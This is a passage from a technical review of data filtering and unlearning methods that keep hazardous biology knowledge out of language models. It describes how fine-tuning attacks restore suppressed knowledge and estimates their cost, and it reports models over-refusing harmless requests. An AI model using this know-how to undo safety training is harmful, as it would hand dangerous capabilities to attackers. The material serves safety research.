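The exponent α is small, so a modest difference in loss corresponds to a huge slowdown. If α were 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss 56% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean one 19% higher.

The slowdown can grow while the gap in loss stays the same. With the same α, if filtering always adds 1 to the loss and the unfiltered loss falls from 4 to 3 as models grow, the slowdown rises from 87 to 315. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter may be a real example, since the damage it did to medicine shows no upward trend with size. Their token filter did somewhat more damage in larger models, but part of the jump at the largest size is because they removed 20% of tokens there and 15% at the smaller sizes.

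Although the slowdown grew with model size, larger filtered models in Rathi and Radford's experiment were still better at medicine than smaller ones. They improved more slowly than the unfiltered models, but a big enough filtered model could know more than a small unfiltered one. For a developer who wants to keep a model below some fixed level of dangerous knowledge, how much the model knows matters more than the slowdown.

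### Exams and open questions

Loss on medical text is also a slightly unfair test of loss masking, because masking stops a model from being trained to predict the kind of tokens it is tested on. Rathi and Radford therefore trained their largest models to answer questions. The filtered models scored around chance on an Indian entrance exam for medical training and a US licensing exam for doctors. Their scores in subjects outside biology and medicine did not fall, but token filtering slightly lowered the biology score.

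The document-filtered model also scored near chance on both exams, although its slowdown was over 200 times smaller. Exam scores can't fall much below chance, so this test can barely distinguish a thorough filter from a moderate one. The unfiltered model had only 1.8 billion weights and can't have had much medical knowledge. In early trials, smaller unfiltered models scored too low on the exams for the researchers to see any effect of filtering.

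Free-form answers distinguish the methods more clearly. The researchers asked the models common health questions from the public HealthSearchQA dataset and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. The token-filtered models scored 10 or 20 times lower than the unfiltered one for correctness (the paper gives both figures) and three to four times lower for relevance and coherence. Document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how to treat an arterial thrombus (a blood clot), the document-filtered model repeated itself but mentioned anticoagulants, whereas the loss-masked model called the clot an infection. The model trained with token removal said a cold is "characterized by a lack of heat" when asked how to tell one from Covid.

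All the models did about equally well on ordinary requests. Token removal was also more resistant than RMU, an unlearning method, to attempts to train the knowledge back in.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model that was never trained on text about a subject might not recognise it, and so might not learn when to refuse. Research on toxic language supports this worry. Rathi and Radford cite studies, by Longpre and colleagues among others, in which models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text were worse at identifying it and harder to train to respond to it properly.

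To see whether the same holds for knowledge, Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-weight chat models to decline health questions in a single sentence and answer ordinary requests as usual, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal declined health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining notably more ordinary requests. The loss-masked model declined slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one, so the improvement came only from removal. The document-filtered model declined ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. This may be partly because it had to refuse in a sentence, since it rarely declined ordinary requests when the researchers taught it to output a single refusal marker instead.

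Their explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. After token removal, medical words are easy to spot because they are almost entirely new to the model. Toxic language is harder to spot this way because it mostly uses common words in a nasty way. This would also explain the trouble with document filtering, which leaves many medical words in otherwise harmless pages, so they are still partly familiar to the model.

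If this is right, a filtered model should recognise medicine as a whole but not be able to tell its branches apart. To check, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal signals. The classifiers separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the remaining gap shrank as the models grew. They were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease.

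That weakness matters for biology, where a useful assistant has to refuse some questions about viruses and answer others. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, studied this harder problem in Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion weights. After ordinary refusal training on hazardous biology questions, the model also refused 97 of 166 virology questions from MMLU. When the researchers also taught it to give the hazardous answers, but only after a special marker controlled by the company running the model, it refused 33. They also varied the share of correct answers in this training from 30% to 100%. The more hazardous knowledge a model kept, the better it confined its refusals to hazardous questions, though the correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 training runs).

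These results conflict less than they first appear to, because the tasks differed. Rathi and Radford needed their models to tell medicine from everything else, which takes little knowledge of medicine. Lee and colleagues needed a line drawn within biology, which seems to require knowledge of what is on both sides of it. However, Lee and colleagues' approach suits only hosted models, since it leaves the hazardous answers in the weights for anyone who obtains the file.

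### Wrong labels

Even Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. To test the effect of less accurate labels, they flipped a random fraction r of the classifier's decisions, which raises the error rate to 0.11 + 0.78r, and trained models of up to 521 million weights on the resulting data. Small increases in error made filtering much less effective when the labels were good, but mattered less once the labels were already bad. Real mistakes may do a different kind of harm from random ones, because a classifier that keeps missing the same sort of text could leave an entire topic in the corpus.

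A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold and remove far more text. In the experiments, this brought larger models closer to the goal of doing badly at medicine and well at everything else, because they could still learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text. It also made the models somewhat worse at all subjects.

Starting late was costly too. When the researchers left the first 40% of training unfiltered, filtering became about ten times less effective.

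A developer may not find an autoencoder with suitable features for weapons-related subjects, but token classifiers also learned well from cruder labels. When Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or documents and every token took that label, the resulting filters were only slightly worse. A large token classifier trained on the output of a much weaker one became more accurate than the weaker one, whereas a document classifier trained in the same way became less accurate.

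### Larger models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested the size trend on models of 50 million to 5 billion weights. They mainly studied how to confine a subject to a removable part of the network, but also trained ordinary filtered models for comparison. The training data for these models included virology but left out cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp. For each size, the researchers worked out how far into its training an unfiltered model reached the filtered model's loss on the missing subjects. That point came earlier as models grew, while performance on general text and virology held steady.

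They suspect that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which a filtered model can learn from other text. Larger models gain more from facts specific to the subject, which filtering removes.

The experiment resembles the real problem in one respect, because all the specialist subjects together added only 1% to the general text, whereas medical pages made up nearly a fifth of Rathi and Radford's corpus. But Roland and colleagues did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes, and their labels were nearly perfect because each subject came from its own collection of papers or code. In a separate test with 400-million-weight models, they hid half the labels and treated unlabelled text as harmless. Filtering then nearly stopped working, and the filtered model did as well on the forbidden subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the way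 through its training. This agrees with OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, in which removing about half of several biology datasets had little visible effect.

The trend also appears in models trained on protein sequences, which learn to fill in missing amino acids. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models, with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering harmed predictions about viral proteins more with each step up in size, but barely changed predictions about other proteins. Here too, the filtered models kept improving as they grew. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.071 with filtering and by 0.196 without it. The researchers trained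 only one model per setting, so the exact figures are uncertain.

O'Brien and colleagues' models, at 6.9 billion weights, are larger than any of these, but they are all the same size, so they can't show a trend. The trend might reverse in much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether models that learn more from each example need more extensive filtering. Labelling could also become harder. Rathi and Radford used labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, which the developer of the world's strongest model couldn't do.

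## Removing or suppressing knowledge after training

A developer has to filter the data before training. If the filter misses something, or if a subject starts to look dangerous only later, the finished model will already contain the knowledge. The usual remedy is a short extra round of training, which needs very little labelled text. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), standard unlearning methods used less than 0.01% as much text as pretraining.

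### Refusing, disrupting and erasing

After such training, a model may fail to answer a question about a pathogen for any of three reasons. It may have learned to recognise and refuse such questions. Text about the subject may produce internal signals that the rest of the network can't use, so the model guesses or writes gibberish. Or the knowledge may be gone, as if the model had never been trained on text about the subject.

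Disrupting a model's access to knowledge and erasing that knowledge both lower its exam score to chance, so evaluators can't use the score to tell which has happened. The difference matters most once someone has the weights, because further training can restore whatever knowledge is still in them.

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse requests. RMU and circuit breaking disrupt the model's internal response. Gradient ascent is meant to erase knowledge, but the evidence suggests that it mostly suppresses what the model writes. Latent adversarial training and TAR make another method's effects more robust. Nobody has yet shown that any of these methods erases a whole subject from a large model, and the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this an open challenge.

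### Refusal training

Refusal training needs examples of requests and answers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) paired each harmful request with both a refusal and a harmful answer. One term in their loss made the refusal more probable, and another made the harmful answer less probable. They generated the examples with language models, so they needed no experts. They also mixed in ordinary conversations to keep the model helpful.

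Refusal training can change any of the weights, but a model satisfies the objective as soon as it begins its answer with a refusal, so the objective creates no pressure to remove the facts. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argue that anyone who gets past the refusal can still trigger the internal states that lead to a harmful answer. Carefully written prompts defeat refusal training fairly often. They defeat methods that act on internal signals less often, but no method resists all such prompts.

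The typical side effect is that the model also refuses some harmless requests. The effect was small in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests. Llama-2-7B's compliance with harmless requests fell from 97.6% to 93.6%, with an error of 3.5 points, and Llama-3-8B's stayed at 100%.

### Gradient ascent

Pretraining lowers −log p, the model's error in predicting the next token. Gradient ascent raises this error on a forget set, texts that represent the domain to be forgotten. The simplest version needs no other data and can change every weight in the model.

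The trouble is that −log p has no upper limit. Even when the model has become hopeless at predicting virology papers, the training keeps pushing it to get worse, and the damage spreads to its use of language in general. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, describe the result as catastrophic collapse. The usual correction is to add a retain set, which is text that the model should still predict well:

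loss = L_retain − L_forget

Each L is the average −log p on that set. Both terms affect the same weights, so they are hard to balance. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested LLMU, a method that raises the loss on a forget set, on the open-weight model Zephyr-7B. The model's score on WMDP-Bio fell only from 63.7% to 59.5%, but its MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 44.7% and its score on a conversation test fell from 7.33 to 1.00.

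Negative preference optimisation (NPO) deals with the missing limit. Let r be the probability that the model now gives a forget-set text, divided by the probability it gave that text originally. The loss that Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, write out for NPO then simplifies to

loss = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

The constant β controls how soon the push fades as r shrinks. At the start, r is 1 and the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, it has fallen to 2% of its original strength by the time the text is a hundred times less probable.

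NPO has another weakness because it still trains only the model's output. The probabilities of all possible continuations must add up to one, so when training makes one sentence less likely, others must become more likely. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) proposes that much of the probability moves to sentences that were already likely, many of which are paraphrases of the first. The model may then stop reproducing a passage but still give its content in other words.

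### RMU

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, trains the model's internal signals instead of its output. At each layer, the network represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. RMU picks one layer, ℓ, and minimises a loss with two parts:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average over forget-set tokens t of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²

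L_retain = average over retain-set tokens t of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

M_new(t) is the hidden state for token t at layer ℓ in the model under training, and M_old(t) is the same token's hidden state in an untouched copy. The double bars with the square stand for squared distance. The vector u is a random direction of length one, which the researchers draw once and keep fixed. The number c sets how far along u the hidden states should move, and α sets the weight of the retain set.

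On virology text, the training therefore drives the hidden states towards the same distant point, c·u, whatever the token. Later layers receive unusually large values that carry little information, and can't use them. On other text, the retain loss keeps the hidden states where they were. The training changes only the weights in layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ.

For biology, Li and colleagues used the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They had also collected harmless biology text for the retain set, but RMU worked better with unrelated text, because similar text risked teaching the model the removed knowledge again. Using unrelated text made the removal imprecise, and performance on introductory virology dropped sharply. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general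 ability.

| Model | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | Above-chance score lost | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 31.2% | 84% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 30.7% | 89% | 72.6% | 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% | 34.0% | 82% | 68.2% | 67.1% |

RMU's results were by far the best in 2024. The three other methods Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B left its WMDP-Bio score at 43.8% or higher and lowered its MMLU score by about seven points or more. The researchers also tested the model on 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. It scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after RMU. This is rare direct evidence that WMDP results also hold for more hazardous material.

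After RMU, the models scored between 31% and 34%. The strongly filtered model of O'Brien and colleagues, which could still use the test's shortcuts, scored about 40%. RMU therefore probably disrupted the models' ability to handle the questions at all, instead of removing the knowledge needed to answer them.

Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read the right answer from the model's internal signals. The probe did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than mask the knowledge. But RMU is designed to scramble those signals, so the probe's failure is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone from the weights. RMU leaves the later layers unchanged, and the researchers acknowledge that, because it changes only three layers, it may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

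### Circuit breaking

Zou and colleagues developed circuit breaking from the same idea, but without a random target. Let h_old be the model's original internal response to a harmful text and h_new its response after training. The rerouting loss is

max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

The cosine is 1 when the two responses point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training lowers it to 0 but no further, which makes sense because an exactly opposite response would carry the same information with the sign reversed. Zou and colleagues found this more effective than training towards a random direction, which needs careful tuning of the distance c.

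A second loss keeps responses to the retain set close to the originals. Only the rerouting loss counts at the start of training, and weight then shifts gradually to the second loss until both count equally at the end.

Training leaves the original weights frozen and adds low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the output of chosen layers. O'Brien and colleagues put adapters at six layers of their 6.9-billion-weight models. The method needs examples of harmful text and of harmless text (the retain set). If a model already refuses well, a harmful request triggers a refusal, and the training never reaches the response it is meant to disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from many examples and kept only the harmful answers. They also added refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing harmful requests.

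The method had slight side effects when used against harmful behaviour in general, lowering Llama-3-8B's conversation score from 8.05 to 8.00. When researchers use it to remove a whole scientific subject, the side effects depend heavily on the forget set.

### Training against a simulated attack

The remaining two methods build an attack into the training. In latent adversarial training, each step first searches for a small change, δ, to the model's internal signals that would bring out the unwanted text. It then updates the weights so that the model behaves well even with δ in place. Sheshadri and colleagues found that disturbing several layers at once worked best, and usually chose four evenly spaced layers.

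Latent adversarial training can strengthen other unlearning methods. In tests on Zephyr-7B, with WMDP's papers as the forget set, a version of gradient ascent lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 62.5% to 37.4% on its own and to 26.9% with latent adversarial training. General ability still fell, with the score on AGIEval, a collection of academic and professional exams, dropping from 39.5% to 30.2% with gradient ascent alone and to 32.1% with the combination. Adding latent adversarial training to RMU lowered the MMLU score by about one further point and the AGIEval score by about two. The method is hard to set up because results depend on the choice of layers, the data and the size of δ, the perturbation applied to the model's internal activations, and training can become numerically unstable.

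TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, simulates an attack on the weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first apply an ordinary safeguard. They then repeatedly imitate an attacker who trains the model for 64 steps to restore the knowledge, and adjust the starting weights so that the attack would turn out worse:

minimise λ₁ · (average over attacks of L_TR after the attack) + λ₂ · L_retain

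L_TR measures how much the attack has achieved, L_retain protects other abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. Calculating exactly how each starting weight affects the result of 64 training steps would take a great deal of computation, so the researchers treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights.

When L_TR aimed to maximise the attacker's prediction error, the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. Rewarding the model for spreading its probability evenly over all possible tokens worked better and held the attacker back for the whole run.

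TAR needs a forget set, a retain set and a range of simulated attacks, and it updates the whole model. On Llama-3-8B it reduced the WMDP-Bio score from 70.5% to 28.1%, and the score averaged 35.2% after 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, compared with 64.9% for RMU. It also gave one of the few results on chemistry, where the score fell from 47.8% to 28.4%. But it also substantially reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects, by 12.6 points in the biology experiment and by an average of 10.6 points across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

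O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it takes a lot of compute, is delicate, and was found in two later studies to resist fine-tuning poorly and make the model less fluent. They consider circuit breaking with latent adversarial training closely related to TAR. The main difference is that its simulated attacker changes the model's internal signals instead of its weights.

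### Building a forget set without experts

All of these methods except refusal training depend on a forget set. Experts built the one for WMDP by deciding which threats and subfields mattered and then finding suitable papers. A developer worried about a new subject would have to repeat that work.

In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, write the forget set from only the name of the subject. The model listed ten subdomains. For each subdomain, it wrote 20 bullet points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, for a total of 800. It then turned each bullet point into five short textbook chapters. The researchers split the 4,000 chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest.

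They compared this textbook with the experts' papers and with two cheaper sets. GPT-4o-mini made one by picking relevant samples from large public text collections and the other by listing key facts about a keyword. The table shows WMDP-Bio scores after unlearning with each set. Before unlearning, Mistral-7B scored 67.5% and Llama-3-8B 71.0%.

| Forget set | Mistral, RMU | Mistral, circuit breaking | Llama, RMU | Llama, circuit breaking |
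|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' papers | 30.9% | 28.0% | 27.8% | 29.2% |
| Generated textbook | 30.9% | 31.8% | 49.2% | 37.7% |
| Filtered web text | 31.7% | 37.5% | 56.7% | 26.8% |
| Generated key facts | 45.7% | 37.5% | 71.2% | 67.2% |

Zhu and colleagues call the textbook comparable to the experts' papers. That is fair for cybersecurity, where the two did about equally well in most pairings of model and method, but generous for biology, where the textbook did worse in five of six pairings on their combined measure of forgetting and general ability. However, the experts' set had an advantage because it includes the papers on which the exam questions were based.

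A poor forget set can also seriously damage a model's general abilities. When filtered web text was the forget set, circuit breaking reduced Mistral's MMLU score from 59.6% to 28.6%, which is close to guessing. The web samples probably contained so much ordinary language that the method disrupted the model's response to text in general.

### Results since RMU

By 2026, researchers could routinely get a small model to score near chance on WMDP-Bio. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested many methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Circuit breaking brought the score to 25.1%, RMU to 25.9%, NPO to 28.2% and TAR to 29.0%. A variant of gradient ascent with a retain set brought it to 22.7%. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) brought it to 20.4%, a little below chance, perhaps because the model had come to favour one answer letter.

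Because so many methods reach the floor on WMDP, their side effects distinguish them better than their WMDP scores do. Even for a single method, side effects vary widely between studies. On 8-billion-weight Llama models, RMU with the experts' papers lowered MMLU scores by 1.5 points outside biology in Tamirisa and colleagues' experiments and by about four points on the full exam in Zhu and colleagues'. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the score by almost 20 points, from 65.1% to 45.5%. The three teams used different settings and retain data, so a single figure for RMU's side effects means little.

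Xiao and colleagues also tested a correction called CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), which removes from each weight update the part that would affect the signals most widely shared between texts. RMU with CIR left the biology score at 27.9% and MMLU at 63.7%, keeping nearly all of the general ability that plain RMU had destroyed. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes another method, UUE, which lowered WMDP scores more than RMU did on two models and left MMLU scores slightly higher.

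A low score on a test of hazardous knowledge is weak evidence that the knowledge has been erased. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and redirects Zephyr-7B's internal signals while the model is running. This lowered the model's cybersecurity score on WMDP from 43.1% to 26.5%, with a loss of less than a point on MMLU. RMU had reached 28.2% on the same test. Because the weights were unchanged, they still contained all the original knowledge.

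### Why the knowledge survives

The leading explanation is that later training tends to add only a thin wrapper. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, based this view on small networks whose abilities they knew exactly. In one experiment, they took a network that could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string and trained it to count another letter, using strings in which the two counts always differed by the same number, q. The network could get every answer right by still counting the first letter and adding q.

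In experiments like this one, further training usually added a small modification to the old ability. The researchers could often restore the ability by deleting a few weights or neurons, and a simple classifier could still read the old answers from the network's internal signals. They found similar behaviour in language models trained on short children's stories.

Jain and colleagues studied only ordinary fine-tuning with small adjustments. Unlearning methods are designed to do damage and might change a model more deeply, but studies of unlearned models suggest that they mostly don't. Lee, Kim and Jo cite work by Hong and colleagues, who found that unlearning by fine-tuning changed how strongly the last layers drew on stored information but left that information intact. Patil and colleagues found that the middle layers of unlearned models still contained answers that were supposed to be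 gone. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) generalises from such findings, conjecturing that existing methods suppress the output while the knowledge remains in the hidden states.

The experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues is the most telling because it tests the best result any unlearning method could achieve, judged by a model's output. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and a second one, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the first model to copy the oracle in both languages until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. But when they trained both models on Korean, the copy learned it much faster than the oracle did.

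Something must have survived in the old weights, because a network that started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs was about as slow to learn Korean as the oracle. This is why some researchers follow unlearning with distillation into a fresh network. The team got the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract. The models were tiny and the subjects very broad, so the size of the effect may differ for a narrow scientific subject in a large model. But the experiment shows that a model can behave exactly as if knowledge has been removed while still retaining it.

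The design of RMU and circuit breaking also suggests that they suppress knowledge rather than remove it. RMU trains only three layers, and circuit breaking adds small adapters while leaving the original weights unchanged.

### Attempts at deeper erasure

Xiao and colleagues describe more precisely what the wrapper consists of. They recorded Llama-3.1-8B's internal signals on a forget set and found that a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, while many minor ones accounted for the rest. Unlearning mainly moved the signals along the dominant directions. Further training reversed these changes most easily, often by more than 90%.

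Their simplified mathematical model of training gives, for each direction,

share of the change undone ≈ 1 − exp(−k·σ²·T)

Here σ² is the variance of the signals in that direction, T is the number of steps of further training and k is a constant. If a dominant direction has 100 times the variance of a minor one, further training that undoes 99% of the change in the dominant direction undoes less than 5% of the change in the minor one.

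The researchers therefore built Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the dominant directions before calculating the unlearning loss, so that the training has to use the minor ones. They added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, a method that pushes the outputs of part of each layer to right angles with the originals. After RMU and further training, a model that had originally scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity part of WMDP recovered to 54.6%. With MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU combined, it recovered only to 31.6%, and its MMLU score barely changed.

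MCU accounts for only part of the reduction. MLP Breaking alone ended at 55.8%, adding CIR lowered this to 37.2%, and adding MCU lowered it by another 5.6 points. When the researchers added MCU to plain RMU, the results changed by about one point in both cybersecurity and biology.

A more recent method, BECON, also aims at durability. According to *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), Zephyr-7B treated with NPO returned to 63% on WMDP-Bio, about its original score, after further training on 60 samples from the forget set. With BECON added to NPO, it reached 36%.

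However, slow recovery doesn't prove that knowledge was erased, because a method can also make the weights harder to train. Rosati and colleagues did this deliberately with SpecDef, an algorithm that rescales some of the weights and inserts layers that cancel the effect. The model keeps all its knowledge and gives the same answers, but ordinary further training becomes much slower.

Lee, Kim and Jo try to measure erasure more directly. They take the hidden states of an unlearned model at one layer and insert them into the original model while it processes the same sentence. If the original model can still complete the fact, the inserted states must still carry it. For each layer l, let b_l be the resulting drop in the log-probability of the right answer, and let a_l be the drop when the inserted states come from a model never trained on the fact. The Unlearning Depth Score is the average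 of b_l / a_l, weighted by a_l, over the layers that encode the fact, with each ratio limited to between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and a score of 1 means the unlearned model retains no more of the fact than a model never trained on it.

In tests on Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights, a model trained on only half of the target facts scored close to 0.5, the correct value. At the smallest size, the score was also better than 19 other measures at distinguishing models trained with the facts from models trained without them. The facts came from a benchmark of invented information, so nobody knows how well the score works for a scientific subject that overlaps with related subjects. The score also requires a comparison model trained without the target data, and a developer who had such a model at full scale could release it instead.

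## How much further training brings the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads or steals a filtered model can train it on the text that the developer left out, just as they can retrain a model after unlearning. Filtering protects better than unlearning only if the filtered model takes more text, computing or skill to retrain.

### Filtering against circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues compared the two defences directly by training both their filtered models and the models protected by circuit breaking on WMDP's collection of hazard-related biology papers. Each run went through the papers twice, a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. They ran this attack on each model four times, twice changing all the weights and twice training only small adapters, and averaged the scores.

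In a blog post about the study, O'Brien and colleagues report that after only a little of this training, the model protected by circuit breaking again scored as high on WMDP as the unprotected one. The filtered models also learned from the papers, but much more slowly.

The researchers then repeated the attack with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the biology papers. The filtered models' scores did not change, but circuit breaking failed again. This is the study's clearest evidence that circuit breaking had left the knowledge in the weights, because general encyclopedia articles could hardly have taught the models the answers to specialist virology questions.

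That result also matters to people with no bad intentions. Organisations routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, and doing this to a circuit-broken model could remove the safeguard without anyone noticing. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model did no harm, but at best it made the model slightly more resistant to further training.

A real attacker would probably not have papers so closely matched to the exam. But O'Brien and colleagues tried only a few kinds of attack and think others would probably work better, so 10,000 steps is not a guaranteed minimum.

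They describe filtering as more than ten times as resistant as earlier safeguards that other teams had undone within several hundred training steps, and often far fewer. None of the ten earlier studies they list had trained for more than 3,000 steps, and several stopped at 20 or fewer, because the safeguards tested didn't require a longer attack.

### Whether the filtered models recovered fully

Later accounts of this experiment disagree about whether further training restored the filtered model's knowledge. A University of Oxford news release (2025) quotes Stephen Casper, one of the lead researchers, as saying that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Maiwald and colleagues write that further training on up to 305 million tokens is enough to recover the lost performance.

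According to the blog post, every model's WMDP score rose during the attack, so the filtered models could acquire the knowledge. But after 305 million tokens they were still "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered model. The researchers counted a safeguard as resistant if the score stayed below that of the unfiltered model, and they say they do not expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good data. The amount needed for full recovery remains unknown.

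Matching the unfiltered model was also a fairly low target. With the answer options hidden, that model scored about 11 points above chance, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a popular open-weight model of similar size, scored about 21 points above. If a filter worked equally well on a model that scored as high as Llama, the attacker would have nearly twice as much to regain, which would presumably take more training.

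### Filtering against RMU

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford did measure full recovery, though in smaller models and with medical knowledge standing in for CBRN knowledge. They trained each protected model on biomedical articles until it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, using the settings that got it there fastest. The table shows how much text this took for models with 1.8 billion weights, as a multiple of the amount needed to undo RMU.

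| Safeguard | Text needed for full recovery |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

Token removal did very well, but document filtering only narrowly beat RMU, which is surprising given O'Brien and colleagues' result. The studies tested different unlearning methods, and Rathi and Radford's document filter was less strict. It let through partly medical pages, and a model that has learned some medicine from them has less to relearn.

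The factor of 1.5 is based on full recovery, so it doesn't show how quickly each model improves at first. Under attack, the RMU model's loss fell steeply within a couple of steps, while the filtered models improved gradually. An attacker content with most of the knowledge would therefore get it from the RMU model sooner than you would expect from that ratio.

RMU was the easiest of the four safeguards to undo, although it had looked like the strongest before the attack. The RMU model's loss on medical text started at 10.7, about three times that of the model trained with token removal. That is almost as high as the loss of about 11.5 that a model would have if it guessed at random, giving every token in its vocabulary of about 100,000 the same probability.

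### The price of an attack

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that anyone with a suitable dataset could undo O'Brien and colleagues' filter for less than $100. They start from the reported time of about 17 hours on two H200s, a type of Nvidia chip that cloud companies rent out by the hour, and assume that this covered all four runs:

17 hours × 2 chips ÷ 4 runs = 8.5 chip-hours per run, on average

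A run that changes all the weights takes somewhat longer than one that trains only adapters, so its estimated compute is about 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour.

O'Brien and colleagues' wording leaves open whether the 17 hours covered all the runs or each one. A rough calculation supports the cheaper reading. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so one run needs

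6 × 6.9 billion weights × 305 million tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H200 working at 40% of its peak speed would finish in about nine hours. If each run did take 17 hours on both chips, the price would still be small, at $170.

However, the $50 covers only the partial recovery that O'Brien and colleagues observed. Full recovery would cost more, but probably not enough to deter anyone who had got that far, as O'Brien and colleagues concede. Even if it took ten times as much training, the computing would cost about $500, and someone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands.

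### Protein models that recovered completely

Maiwald and colleagues also measured how much further training their own filtered protein models needed to recover fully. They trained these models on the viral sequences they had left out, and counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size.

Further training restored all or nearly all of the knowledge at every model size. The table lists the cost of recovery on two tasks, filling in missing amino acids and predicting the effects of mutations. The researchers report a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model on the first task. The other costs are calculated from the amounts of computing they report, using the same assumptions ($4 per hour for an H100 chip working at 34% of its peak speed).

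| Model size | Missing amino acids | Effects of mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under $0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1–1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–24 |

The prices are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals during the retraining. The figures for amino acids come from a group of viruses on which the models' performance was slow to recover. At 650 million weights, recovery on viruses on official biosecurity control lists took only about a third as much computing. The retraining made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but the loss was less than a tenth of the gain on viral ones.

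Some of the lost ability came back without any viral data. When the researchers trained the filtered 3-billion-weight model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap on viral mutations and 33% of the gap on a separate set of viral measurements. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the filtered one stayed behind. Still, this is a reason not to rely too much on the WikiText result, because Wikipedia articles have little to do with virology and harmless text from a closely related science might restore more.

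### The earlier work on Evo 2

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, so that the model could not help anyone design human viruses. Two teams tested whether further training of the 7-billion-weight version would undo this.

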